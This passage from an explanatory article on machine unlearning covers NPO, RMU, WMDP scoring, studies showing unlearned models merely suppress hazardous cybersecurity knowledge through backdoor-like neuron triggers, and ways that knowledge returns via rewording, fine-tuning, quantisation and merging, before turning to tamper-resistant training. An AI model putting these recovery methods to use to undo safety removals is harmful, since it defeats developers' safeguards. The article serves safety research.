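These ratios are so small because they refer to whole texts. A 20-token passage reaches $10^{-20}$ when each token has become ten times less likely. Gradient ascent gets from there to $10^{-30}$ in 23 more steps, whereas NPO needs thousands. The developer therefore has much more time to stop, and a text that the model has already forgotten no longer dominates the training. If $\beta$ is close to zero, $w$ stays near 1 and the updates no longer slow down.

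NPO limits the damage but doesn't make it more selective. It still lowers the probability of "the" along with that of the hazardous terms, and it still doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Both losses also depend only on the network's output probabilities, so any weight change that lowers those probabilities reduces the loss, even if it alters only the last few layers.

### Representation misdirection

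Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ignores the output and works on the middle of the network. For each token, every layer passes on a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which later layers compute the next word. RMU picks one layer and trains the model to replace its hidden state on hazardous text with a meaningless one:

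$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(x_t) - c\,u\big\|^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\big\|h_\theta(x_t) - h_{\theta^*}(x_t)\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $h_\theta(x_t)$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $D_r$ is the retain set. The developer draws a random unit vector $u$ once, before training starts, and multiplies it by $c$ to make it longer. The second loss keeps the hidden states on ordinary text close to those of the frozen original model.

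Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the original model produces (1, 0) for a sentence about hacking. With $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = 10, the target is (6, 8). The forget loss for this token starts at (1 − 6)² + (0 − 8)² = 89 and reaches zero when the layer produces (6, 8). Pretraining prepared the later layers for states like (1, 0), but the new state is ten times as long and points in an arbitrary direction, so their output is likely to be useless. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, training settles instead of diverging.

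RMU trains the edited layers to produce nonsense on hazardous text and normal states elsewhere, so they have to tell the two apart. The model must therefore keep, or even sharpen, its ability to recognise the hazardous subject.

Li and colleagues report that RMU lowers scores on hazardous questions while preserving general abilities in areas such as biology and computer science. This holds on standard tests, but they cover only a small part of what a model can do. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) searched for side effects that fixed benchmarks miss. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of the test cases, although the original model could answer them. This figure is the maximum from a deliberate search for weak spots, so an ordinary user would meet far fewer such failures. Still, an unchanged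 score on a general test doesn't prove that the retain set has preserved the model's other abilities.

### What a WMDP score measures

Researchers usually use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark to test whether unlearning has worked on hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues released it in March 2024 together with RMU. Its 3,668 questions cover biology, cybersecurity (1,987 questions) and chemistry (408).

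The consortium that wrote the questions removed sensitive information before releasing them, because a public test about how to make a weapon would help people make one. The test therefore relies on the assumption that a model that lacks the proxy knowledge also lacks the dangerous knowledge. This seems reasonable for a model that was never trained on the field, but less so after unlearning, because a method can train the model to fail on text that resembles the questions without removing the dangerous facts they leave out.

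Testing software normally compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four choices and counts the highest as its answer, instead of using text the model writes. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scores WMDP's biology questions this way. A model that guesses on 1,987 questions will nearly always score between 23% and 27%, because chance typically moves the score only about one percentage point from the expected 25%.

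A score of about 25% on a four-choice test doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge being tested. A model that always chooses A also scores about 25%, and so does one whose hidden states have turned to noise by the time it has to choose. Either model might still be able to answer correctly if the interference were removed. A score well below 25% would be evidence of knowledge, because something in the model must pick out the right answer for it to avoid that answer more often than chance.

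A model that scores near chance may also retain some of the knowledge. If it retains the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 28% then means that it retains 4% of the answers, or about 80 of the cybersecurity questions. Whether those 80 answers matter depends on which ones they are, which can't be determined from the score.

### Twenty-three models that had "forgotten" hacking

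Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for remaining knowledge in models with such scores. They did the study in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it in November 2026 on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They studied 23 publicly released models that had undergone unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge, comparing each with its original. According to the news site Infobae, accuracy on the standard cybersecurity test had fallen towards chance.

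In the standard format, the model sees four lettered options and picks a letter. Shone and Dunlap then scored the same questions without the letters, by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer. The invented figures below show how the two methods can give different results for one question.

| Invented figures | Correct answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 |
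|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, letters | 70% | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| Unlearned model, letters | 24% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Unlearned model, full text | 41% | 24% | 20% | 15% |

When scored on the answer letters, the unlearned model gets the question wrong and appears to be guessing, but it still ranks the correct answer first when scored on the full text of the answers. In 14 of the 23 models, this was true of most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

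The 14 models had certainly kept something, but it may not always have been knowledge of hacking. A correct answer can rank first because it contains more common words or fits the grammar of the question better. An unlearned model inherits these biases from its original, and they would help it on the same questions that the original got right. As with the erased cats, the best comparison would be a model that never trained on the subject. If that model also ranked, say, 40% of these answers first, a result of 55% would be much weaker evidence of remaining knowledge. Evidence from inside the networks is better.

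### Two ways to hide an answer

Shone and Dunlap's explanation relies on neurons, the individual units in some of a network's layers. Each neuron reacts to certain kinds of text and has one fixed vector of its own. When it reacts with strength $a$, it adds its vector $v$, multiplied by $a$, to the hidden state:

$$h \leftarrow h + a\,v$$

So a neuron that reacts 50 times as strongly pushes the hidden state 50 times as far in the same direction. If it used to add a vector of length 0.2 to a state of length 10, which hardly matters, it now adds a vector of length 10, as long as the state itself.

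Infobae reports that after unlearning with the methods that did best on the standard test, a few neurons reacted 20 to 100 times more strongly to text about cybersecurity and stayed weak on other text. These neurons added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response that a model gives only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Here the trigger is the subject of cybersecurity. RMU's loss trains a model towards a similar pattern, with a large meaningless vector on hazardous text and normal behaviour elsewhere.

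Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO that doesn't need the frozen copy) and TAR (which aims to make unlearning hard to undo) left a different pattern. These models seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and then suppress it near the end. A Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), adds that the neurons responsible had always reacted to every kind of text. Unlearning made them react 3 to 50 times more strongly, or several hundred times with TAR. Since these neurons react to everything, the damage wasn't confined to cybersecurity.

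This is roughly what one would expect from the losses. Gradient ascent and NPO reward the model only for lower probabilities at the output, and a crude change near the output is an easy way to lower them. Neither loss requires the earlier layers to stop computing the answer. But I would not treat the split as a general rule for the two families, because the evidence comes from one subject and a limited set of released models.

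To check that the altered neurons were suppressing the answers, Shone and Dunlap reversed the changes. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the about 460,000 neurons to their behaviour before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again, while resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. They also tested models treated with two methods, K-FADE and CUT. They measured the direction in which unlearning had shifted the hidden states on cybersecurity questions and removed only that shift. The share of questions on which the correct answer ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

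That second test suggests that the count of 14 is too low. The K-FADE and CUT models ranked the correct answer first on 32–47% of questions, which is short of "most questions", so they were apparently among the nine models that seemed to have forgotten. Yet removing a single direction restored most of the answers. Strong enough noise can disrupt the full-text measure as well as the answer letters, so a low result on either doesn't establish whether the knowledge is gone.

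### What deleting a fact would take

The first part of the same research suggests how much a model would have to change to lose a fact. Of the 18 facts tested, 15 each required changes to between 44 and 273 neurons, 凤凰网 reports. In the unlearned models, a few dozen neurons were enough to block answers to many different questions. The two experiments used different criteria, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but it seems unlikely that such a small change could have deleted a whole subject.

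Neurons also help the model recall more than one fact. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron activates on questions about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, making the word "John" more likely in both cases. A developer who deleted it to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

A model that has lost a fact still produces an answer. After the researchers interfered with the neurons that link *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to Gabriel García Márquez, the model's answer was Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the link to the author but could still make a sensible guess from its remaining knowledge. A model that had truly lost some facts about hacking might also guess sensibly, and on a four-option multiple-choice test, sensible guesses score above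 the 25% expected by chance.

According to Infobae, Shone and Dunlap conclude that a method that really erased the dangerous information might do badly on the tests researchers now use. To do well on WMDP, a method must push the model's score down to chance on questions whose answers may not appear in the forget set. Deleting facts one at a time can't achieve that, because the method never sees most of the facts it would need to delete, but a method that recognises the subject and scrambles everything about it can. The benchmark may therefore have unintentionally led researchers towards suppression for years.

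Some researchers suspect that a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge completely if the forget set doesn't cover it. They suggest isolating such knowledge during training instead, as gradient routing does. Other researchers train a new network to imitate an unlearned model, hoping that the new network won't acquire the knowledge still hidden in the old one.

The study examined public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones, and only one part of WMDP. It found hidden knowledge in particular models after particular kinds of unlearning but, as Inc. Russia points out, it doesn't prove that complete removal is impossible in every model. Researchers could still find a better method.

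### Changing the questions

Resetting neurons requires access to the weights, but a study Microsoft Research published a week after Shone and Dunlap's needed only prompts. In *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) studied models that appeared, on standard tests, to have forgotten specific information. In a controlled experiment, they recovered some of this information by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. They conclude that a model can appear to have forgotten information that can still be recovered.

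*Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), an article on the security news site eSecurity Planet, reports that the researchers, from Microsoft and UMass, recovered facts in "up to 84.3% of tests". That is the rate under the most successful conditions, not a typical rate. It also can't be ranked against Shone and Dunlap's 14 of 23, because that figure is a share of models rather than of tests.

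A recovery rate depends heavily on how many attempts count as one test. If a tester asks a four-option question in six different wordings, a model that guesses at random each time will give the right answer at least once in 82% of cases (1 − 0.75⁶). Guessing matters much less when the model has to write out a name or a date, but a leading question can still reveal part of the answer. To measure how much of a high rate comes from memory, testers need to run the same prompts on a model that never learned the facts.

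Even so, a much lower rate than 84.3% would be a problem for some uses of unlearning. If a company has promised to delete a customer's home address, one prompt that recovers it breaks the promise. The address is all the harmful information there is, and whoever obtains it needs no further skill. For weapons or hacking, a recovered fact is a much smaller part of the harm.

### Is recovered knowledge useful to an attacker?

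Knowledge can be recovered from a model after unlearning, but a successful attack requires much more than a recoverable answer, so this does not show that the model is as dangerous as before. Correct answers still rank first, and rewording a question brings facts back. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* reports that fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples can undo much of the effect. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* notes that storing the weights at lower precision can do the same by accident.

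Ranking the right answer first among four is much easier than producing it. In the invented example above, the tester supplied the correct text and the model only had to assign it a slightly higher probability than three alternatives. An attacker has no such list, so the model would have to write the answer without being shown it, in the right place in a longer piece of work, while the noise that unlearning added still disturbed its calculations. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether their models could help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

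Resetting neurons to their earlier behaviour requires knowing that behaviour, which in this study meant having the original model. Someone who has the original has no reason to repair the unlearned copy. The experiment is therefore good evidence about where the knowledge went, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with an unlearned model whose original was never released.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) considers an attacker who can only send prompts. The attacker sees the model's outputs and the scores behind them, but not its weights or training data, and knows which subject the developer tried to remove.

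The paper treats this as a realistic scenario, and the last part surely is, because developers tend to announce what they have removed. An attacker can easily try many wordings, but without the original model or an answer key, they also have to work out which reply is true. A tester who already knows the answers can count one correct reply in ten as a recovery, even though an attacker may not know which of the ten to trust.

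The WMDP benchmark excludes sensitive information from its questions, so a model that recovers every answer has recovered facts considered safe to publish. The proxy argument is that dangerous knowledge probably comes back with them. This may well be right, particularly if unlearning scrambled the model's knowledge of the whole subject, since undoing the scrambling would restore all of it, but it remains an inference. It can also fail in the other direction, because a model could stay at 25% on WMDP under every test so far and still explain a dangerous procedure that none of the 3,668 questions covers.

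To measure usefulness directly, testers could give the same realistic but contained hacking task to four groups of people, each working with a different model: the original, the unlearned model, the unlearned model after attempted recovery, or a model trained without the subject. If the group using the model after attempted recovery did no better than the group using the model trained without the subject, the recovered answers would have had little practical value, however high they ranked. If it did as well as the group using the original model, the unlearning would have protected nobody. Such trials would cost far more than multiple-choice tests, and they would have to include both beginners and experts, because a partly recovered fact that is useless to a beginner may be all that an expert is missing.

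## Does removal survive fine-tuning and other changes to the model?

Erasure and unlearning applied to a finished model usually do not survive further training. In most published tests, fine-tuning brings back much of what the method seemed to remove, often with a few hundred examples or fewer. Less returns with some combinations of method and subject, and papers on a few newer methods report little recovery. Attackers can restore a capability deliberately, but people can also restore it unintentionally when they fine-tune a downloaded model for harmless reasons or compress it to fit on a smaller computer.

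### Image concepts that return by accident

People often customise an image generator by fine-tuning it on pictures of something new. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, tested whether this undoes an earlier erasure. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen pictures from the same broad category as the erased content. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often automatic classifiers found the erased content before and after fine-tuning, for five of the methods.

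| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0% → 100% | 32% → 88% |
| SHS | 8% → 89% | 40% → 100% | 40% → 85% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0% → 0% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

After fine-tuning, ESD lost nearly all of its erasure of celebrities and objects, while UCE barely changed. UCE's stability matters little for unsafe content, because 65% of its pictures were still unsafe before any fine-tuning. Pictures of other celebrities are also somewhat related to the erased ones, so the experiment is better evidence about fine-tuning within a category than on arbitrary pictures.

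Very little training caused some of these failures. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 fine-tuning steps with 250 pictures brought some of them back. Erased objects also appeared in response to prompts for something else. One model that had supposedly forgotten cars drew one when prompted for an airplane.

### The 2026 study of concept revival

How easily a concept returns may depend on which weights the erasure method edits. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) compared four methods on two concepts, Van Gogh's style and golf balls, again in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The methods were ESD-u, ESD-x, UCE and Receler, which adds small trained modules to the network.

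They fine-tuned each erased model on pictures from a newer generator and tested it at ten checkpoints (0 to 9). The training pictures started with subjects close in meaning to the erased concept and moved further away. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of the fine-tuned model's pictures and those pictures matched the prompt almost as well as the original model's did.

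| Method | Weights it edits | Van Gogh's style | Golf balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | All except cross-attention | Returned at checkpoint 6 | Returned at checkpoint 1 |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention only | Did not return | Returned at checkpoint 4 |
| UCE | Cross-attention only | Did not return | Erasure failed from the start |
| Receler | Added modules | Did not return | Did not return |

Golf balls erased with ESD-u came back first, after fine-tuning on only 50 images according to the paper's text (one caption implies 100). These images were the closest in meaning to golf balls, so a user who fine-tuned on landscapes might need more. The number of cases without revival depends partly on the 30% threshold. With UCE, recognition of Van Gogh's style rose from 11% to a peak of 24%, a partial return that falls below the threshold. UCE had never erased golf balls, since the classifier still recognised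 them in 80% of the pictures before fine-tuning.

Aladawi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two versions of ESD to where each one edits the network. ESD-u edits weights throughout the network that ordinary fine-tuning also updates, so fine-tuning can directly reverse the erasure. ESD-x breaks the link between a word and its picture in the cross-attention layers, and they argue that restoring this link takes a more specific training signal. They also suggest that erased objects return sooner than erased styles because the network stores objects more compactly, so fewer weights have to change.

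The location of an edit can't fully explain whether the removed concept returns. Suriyakumar and colleagues mostly used ESD to edit the cross-attention layers too, yet after fine-tuning, 95% of their celebrity pictures showed the right person. UCE edits the same layers, but its removals survived fine-tuning. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect the kind of edit matters, because UCE directly maps the unwanted name to a more general concept such as "a person". The evidence that styles return later than objects comes from a single example of each, although Shi and colleagues' experiments inside edited models also recovered objects more often than styles.

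UCE is less secure against deliberate attempts to restore a concept than against accidental restoration. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) fine-tuned models to reactivate objects erased with ESD or UCE, and after little training the models generated those objects again with high visual quality.

### Harmless fine-tuning of language models

In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared harmless fine-tuning with deliberate attempts to undo unlearning. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, using biosecurity texts as the forget set. They then fine-tuned each model either for 250 steps on one of three unrelated tasks, using about 8,000 examples in all, or for 100 steps on about 400 samples from the forget set. Both kinds of fine-tuning weakened the unlearning, but fine-tuning on the forget set generally weakened it more.

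They repeated the comparison with NPO and RMU on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives its accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25%.

| Qwen2.5-14B | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36% | 32% |
| After fine-tuning on school maths problems | 60% | 32% |
| After fine-tuning on judging whether one sentence follows from another | 70% | 35% |
| After fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews | 53% | 36% |
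| After fine-tuning on the forget set | 69% | 79% |

Harmless fine-tuning barely weakened RMU's removal, but fine-tuning on data about the forgotten subject reversed more of RMU's removal than NPO's. A developer who tested only one kind of fine-tuning could pick the wrong method. NPO's weakness under harmless fine-tuning may partly reflect the damage it had done to the model's other abilities. After unlearning, the NPO model solved none of the maths problems in a general test, so fine-tuning on any sensible text may have restored its ability to answer questions at all, and its hazardous knowledge along with it.

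Fine-tuning on harmless data reverses more of the unlearning when the data overlap more with the forget set. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark built to measure this, found the pattern using datasets that vary in relevance to the forgotten subject but omit the information needed to answer the test questions. All of its harmless datasets reversed some of the unlearning.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on text with a sentence structure similar to the removed material restored more of that material than fine-tuning on text about the same subject. This was true for three unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and NPO. If it holds generally, a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can't protect an unlearned model just by screening customers' data for dangerous topics.

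### Fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge

Fine-tuning on the forget set can raise a model's score either by uncovering knowledge it still had or by teaching that knowledge again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate the two. They collected facts that a model could not infer from one another, such as the years of unconnected historical events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Any improvement on those 157 must come from knowledge that was already in the weights.

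One study tested three methods on Llama 3 8B, including RMU and a version of gradient ascent with a retain set. After fine-tuning, every treated model that had stayed good at other subjects reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. This ratio does not correct for guessing. If the original scored 60% on a four-option test, a model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, for a ratio of 42%. But a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, so the treated model would have kept roughly four-fifths of the original's margin above chance.

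Later experiments mostly agree. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) fine-tuned treated models on data similar to but distinct from the forget set. Most methods had lowered accuracy to below 40%, compared with 35% for guessing. One pass through the new data raised accuracy above 45%, and five raised it to around 50%. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that studies consistently find recovery through relearning.

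The main counterexample is *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduces its own removal method. It tested the method by removing facts on five topics and then fine-tuning the model on two of them. On the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 questions correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. Recovery to 15% is far below what Deeb and Roger found, but the count was still rising slowly. Researchers testing their own method also have less reason than an attacker to search for training that defeats it. Making models resist such training has become a separate research goal.

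### Quantisation

A model can also recover knowledge without any training, through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so many slightly different weights become identical.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied this to models that had unlearned either news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with methods that used a retain set kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision, and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits changed little. The table shows how closely several models continued passages from the novels, on a scale where 100 is an exact match.

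| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, output kept close to the original's on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, no retain set | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The second row is the most useful comparison. Quantisation did not help the retrained model recite the novels, so the text that the other models recited must have come from what they had kept of the novels. The model in the last row scored zero both on the novels and on the knowledge it was meant to keep, so its result is not as good as it looks.

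Quantisation can undo unlearning by rounding away small changes to the weights. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight is 200, so the permitted values are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.6 apart with 8. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight by 1. If the weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two permitted values, it has about a 4% chance of rounding to a different value than before with 4 bits, and a 64% chance with 8. Most weights therefore round to the same 4-bit values as they would have in the original model.

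*QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and says that the two quantised models become indistinguishable when this happens to enough of the weights. This slightly overstates the effect, because the few weights that do cross a boundary change by a full quantisation step. The quantised model therefore keeps a coarse trace of the unlearning.

Later work found that the effect depends heavily on the model and the material. Fan and colleagues saw it again with NPO on the Harry Potter novels, where 4-bit quantisation raised the score for forgotten knowledge from 2.1 to 30.3. On WMDP, however, accuracy after quantisation stayed at 28% for the NPO model and fell from 27% to 26% for the RMU model. They conclude that removing specific texts is less stable under quantisation than removing hazardous knowledge, at least in these tests. They also warn against reading a low score as success. With RMU on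 the novels, 4-bit quantisation lowered the score for forgotten knowledge from 24.4 to 8.2, but also lowered the score for retained knowledge from 59.6 to 25.8.

Some newer unlearning methods withstand quantisation better. The method in *KUDA* (2026) showed no consistent recovery of forgotten knowledge at either 8 or 4 bits. For the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantisation raised the score for forgotten facts by 9.4 points on news articles and lowered it by 5.4 on books. Quantisation seriously undermines some methods, and any developer can test for this with little effort before release.

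### Pruning and merging

Pruning deletes weights that seem to contribute little, usually to make a model smaller or faster. Fan and colleagues list it among the changes that can restore forgotten content, but they did not test it. If unlearning works through a few small modules or altered weights, pruning those could bring back the original behaviour, whereas pruning weights that store the knowledge would weaken it further.

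Merging combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them. Let $\theta$ be the original weights, $u$ the change made by unlearning, and $v$ the change that someone else made by fine-tuning the original for another purpose. The average is

$$\frac{(\theta+u)+(\theta+v)}{2} = \theta + \frac{u}{2} + \frac{v}{2}$$

so merging halves the change that was supposed to remove the knowledge. Whether half of it still suppresses the answers is a question for measurement, and the result may differ from one unlearning method to the next.

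### Why recovery takes so little training

Unlearning changes the weights only slightly, because larger changes would damage other abilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that the benchmark with the Harry Potter novels uses a peak learning rate (the setting for the size of each update) of 0.00001 for unlearning. Llama 3 8B's original training used a peak of 0.0003, 30 times as high. Fan and colleagues' unlearning runs lasted only 125 steps. Because the weights move so little, a short training run can undo the change.

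Much of what the model needs to produce the answers also survives inside it. *PrivUn* (2026) tested 19 methods for unlearning private information and compared how much of it could be recovered in shallow and deeper tests. For 15 of the methods, the gap exceeded 50%. It was smaller for RMU, and an analysis of the layers linked shallow forgetting to changes near the output. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) similarly found that a simple new output layer, trained on an image classifier's frozen internal values after unlearning, could recognise the forgotten class.

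That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network trained to recognise cars and ships may separate pictures of airplanes quite well without having seen any. The same shapes and textures are useful for recognising all three. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) deals with this by comparing treated models with retrained ones. The more a treated model's internal features differed from the retrained model's, the more its behaviour differed after some relearning. Correcting the mismatch also brought later behaviour closer to the retrained model's, which suggests that the leftover features helped cause the recovery.

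Training on a few forgotten facts can restore many others because one change may be suppressing them all. In a toy model, the output for each fact is $s \times k$, where $k$ stores that fact and $s$ is a switch shared by all facts. The correct output is 1. One developer suppresses the facts by lowering $s$ from 1 to 0.1, and another removes them by setting every $k$ to 0. Each then takes one training step on fact A, with the half-squared error and the learning rate of 0.5 used earlier for gradient routing.

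| Toy model | Fact A, before → after | Fact B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed by lowering *s* | 0.10 → 0.57 | 0.10 → 0.55 |
| Removed by setting *k* to 0 | 0 → 0.50 | 0 → 0 |

Learning fact A turned the shared switch back up, so the suppressed model recovered more than half of fact B even though fact B never appeared in the training data. The other model would need to be trained on fact B itself. Deeb and Roger test for this difference in real models.

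There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning can reverse the weight changes made by unlearning. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased one clause of a logical formula from small networks, then fine-tuned them on unrelated clauses. This could still bring back the erased clause. Nearly all of the measured weight change was along the same line as the erasure, so fine-tuning mostly undid the earlier change instead of creating a new representation of the clause.

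Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical account for a simplified, linear diffusion model. They prove that

$$\|P_C(\nabla_W L_t)\|_F \;\geq\; 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The left side is the size of the fine-tuning gradient in the erased concept's directions. On the right, $\gamma$ measures the overlap between those directions and the ones in the fine-tuning data, and $1-\alpha_t$ grows with the noise in the picture. If $\gamma$ is above zero, fine-tuning on something else also pushes the weights towards the erased concept.

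However, the proof assumes that erasure has left nothing in those directions, which would also be true of a model that had never learned the concept. It can therefore explain how harmless data might teach part of a concept, but not why an erased model recovers faster than an untrained one learns. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a theory of leftover knowledge in which unlearning can make a language model less likely to give the forbidden answers while leaving intact the structure that produces them. Under this theory, training on related text can then strengthen that structure, even if the text contains none of the deleted facts. The theory covers only knowledge that a model acquired through fine-tuning, whereas most dangerous knowledge comes from pretraining.

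### Why the results are hard to compare

The amount of training differs widely between tests. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that its method stayed stable under relearning, with its forgetting score falling only from 7.01 to 6.56. That test used 15 examples once, and another used 5 examples three times. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), reversing NPO took more than 100 steps on part of the forget set, so the same model could have passed a test that stopped much earlier.

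A stronger test is not always better, because it can damage the model being tested. *UnAct* (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers on a mixture of forgotten and retained pictures. With one forgotten picture per step, the procedure damaged even the retrained comparison model, whose accuracy on retained pictures fell as low as 4.4% on one dataset. The paper rightly draws no conclusion from those runs. The learning rate can cause the same problem. Deeb and Roger tried several learning rates and reported the one that recovered the most, which is closer to what a determined attacker would do than using a single fixed rate.

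How a model first learned the material also matters. Some benchmarks teach a model invented facts or particular books by fine-tuning and then test whether unlearning removes them. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such benchmarks can make unlearning look more robust to fine-tuning than it is for knowledge from pretraining. Fan and colleagues' quantisation results suggest the opposite, since the novels the model had learned by fine-tuning came back more easily than the hazardous biology. The two studies used different texts and attacks, so neither kind of benchmark can be called easier in general.

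Many tests also lack a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge, which Deeb and Roger call the main problem with measuring relearning time. UnAct's experiments include this comparison. On one type of image classifier, five steps of fine-tuning raised accuracy on the forgotten class to 87.3% for a model treated with the paper's own method and 33.6% for one treated with an older method, while a model retrained without that class stayed at 0.0%. Both treated models had therefore kept a great deal of knowledge about the class, even though one recovered much less than the other.

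*UNO* (2025) ran a similar comparison on image generators, and the result depended on the dataset. For pictures of faces, every treated model recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than the retrained model learned it. For handwritten digits, every treated model produced the forgotten digit less often than the retrained model did after the same training. The retrained model had never been trained on the digit, so missing knowledge alone can't explain why the treated models relearned it more slowly. Unlearning must have changed the weights in a way that made the digit harder to learn, which could be useful protection or just damage.

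## Can a model be trained to resist having the capability restored?

A developer can try to train a model before release so that later fine-tuning on harmful data fails to restore the removed capability. A few such defences have withstood hundreds of training steps, while ordinary unlearning often fails within dozens. When testers trained for longer, most of the defences they tried failed.

### Putting an attacker inside the training loop

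Ordinary unlearning looks for weights that do badly on hazardous questions now. Tamper resistance requires weights that will still do badly after somebody else has trained them. This creates two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The attacker starts from the released weights and looks for better ones for a harmful purpose, and the defender looks for starting weights from which that search fails. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, write the defender's problem as

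$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\,D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\,D_{\text{retain}})$$

The inner problem, attack(θ), gives the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned the model for a fixed number of steps. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a collection of such attacks, $\mathcal{A}$. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked model still does badly on the hazardous texts $D_{\text{TR}}$. The retain loss combines the error on ordinary text with a penalty for changes in the hidden states, and the two $\lambda$ settings set the balance between the two losses. Without the retain loss, the defender could overwrite the weights with noise, which would resist tampering very well but make the model useless.

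Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, starts from a model that has already gone through a simpler kind of unlearning. In each round, the program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It then computes the gradient of $L_{\text{TR}}$ on the copy, which gives the change in weights that would make the copy worse at the hazardous subject. It applies this change to the original model, together with the change from the retain loss, and discards the copy. Using the copy's gradient is a shortcut, since an exact calculation would have to trace how every original weight influenced all 64 steps. The experiments on hazardous knowledge ran for 750 rounds.

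The toy model from the previous section can illustrate two rounds. Its output is *s* × *k*, and unlearning has lowered the switch *s* to 0.1 but left the stored fact *k* at 1. The simulated attacker takes one step per round, with the same error and learning rate as before. The defender minimizes half the square of the attacked copy's output, also with a learning rate of 0.5 and with no retain loss.

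| Stage | *s* | *k* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model after unlearning | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
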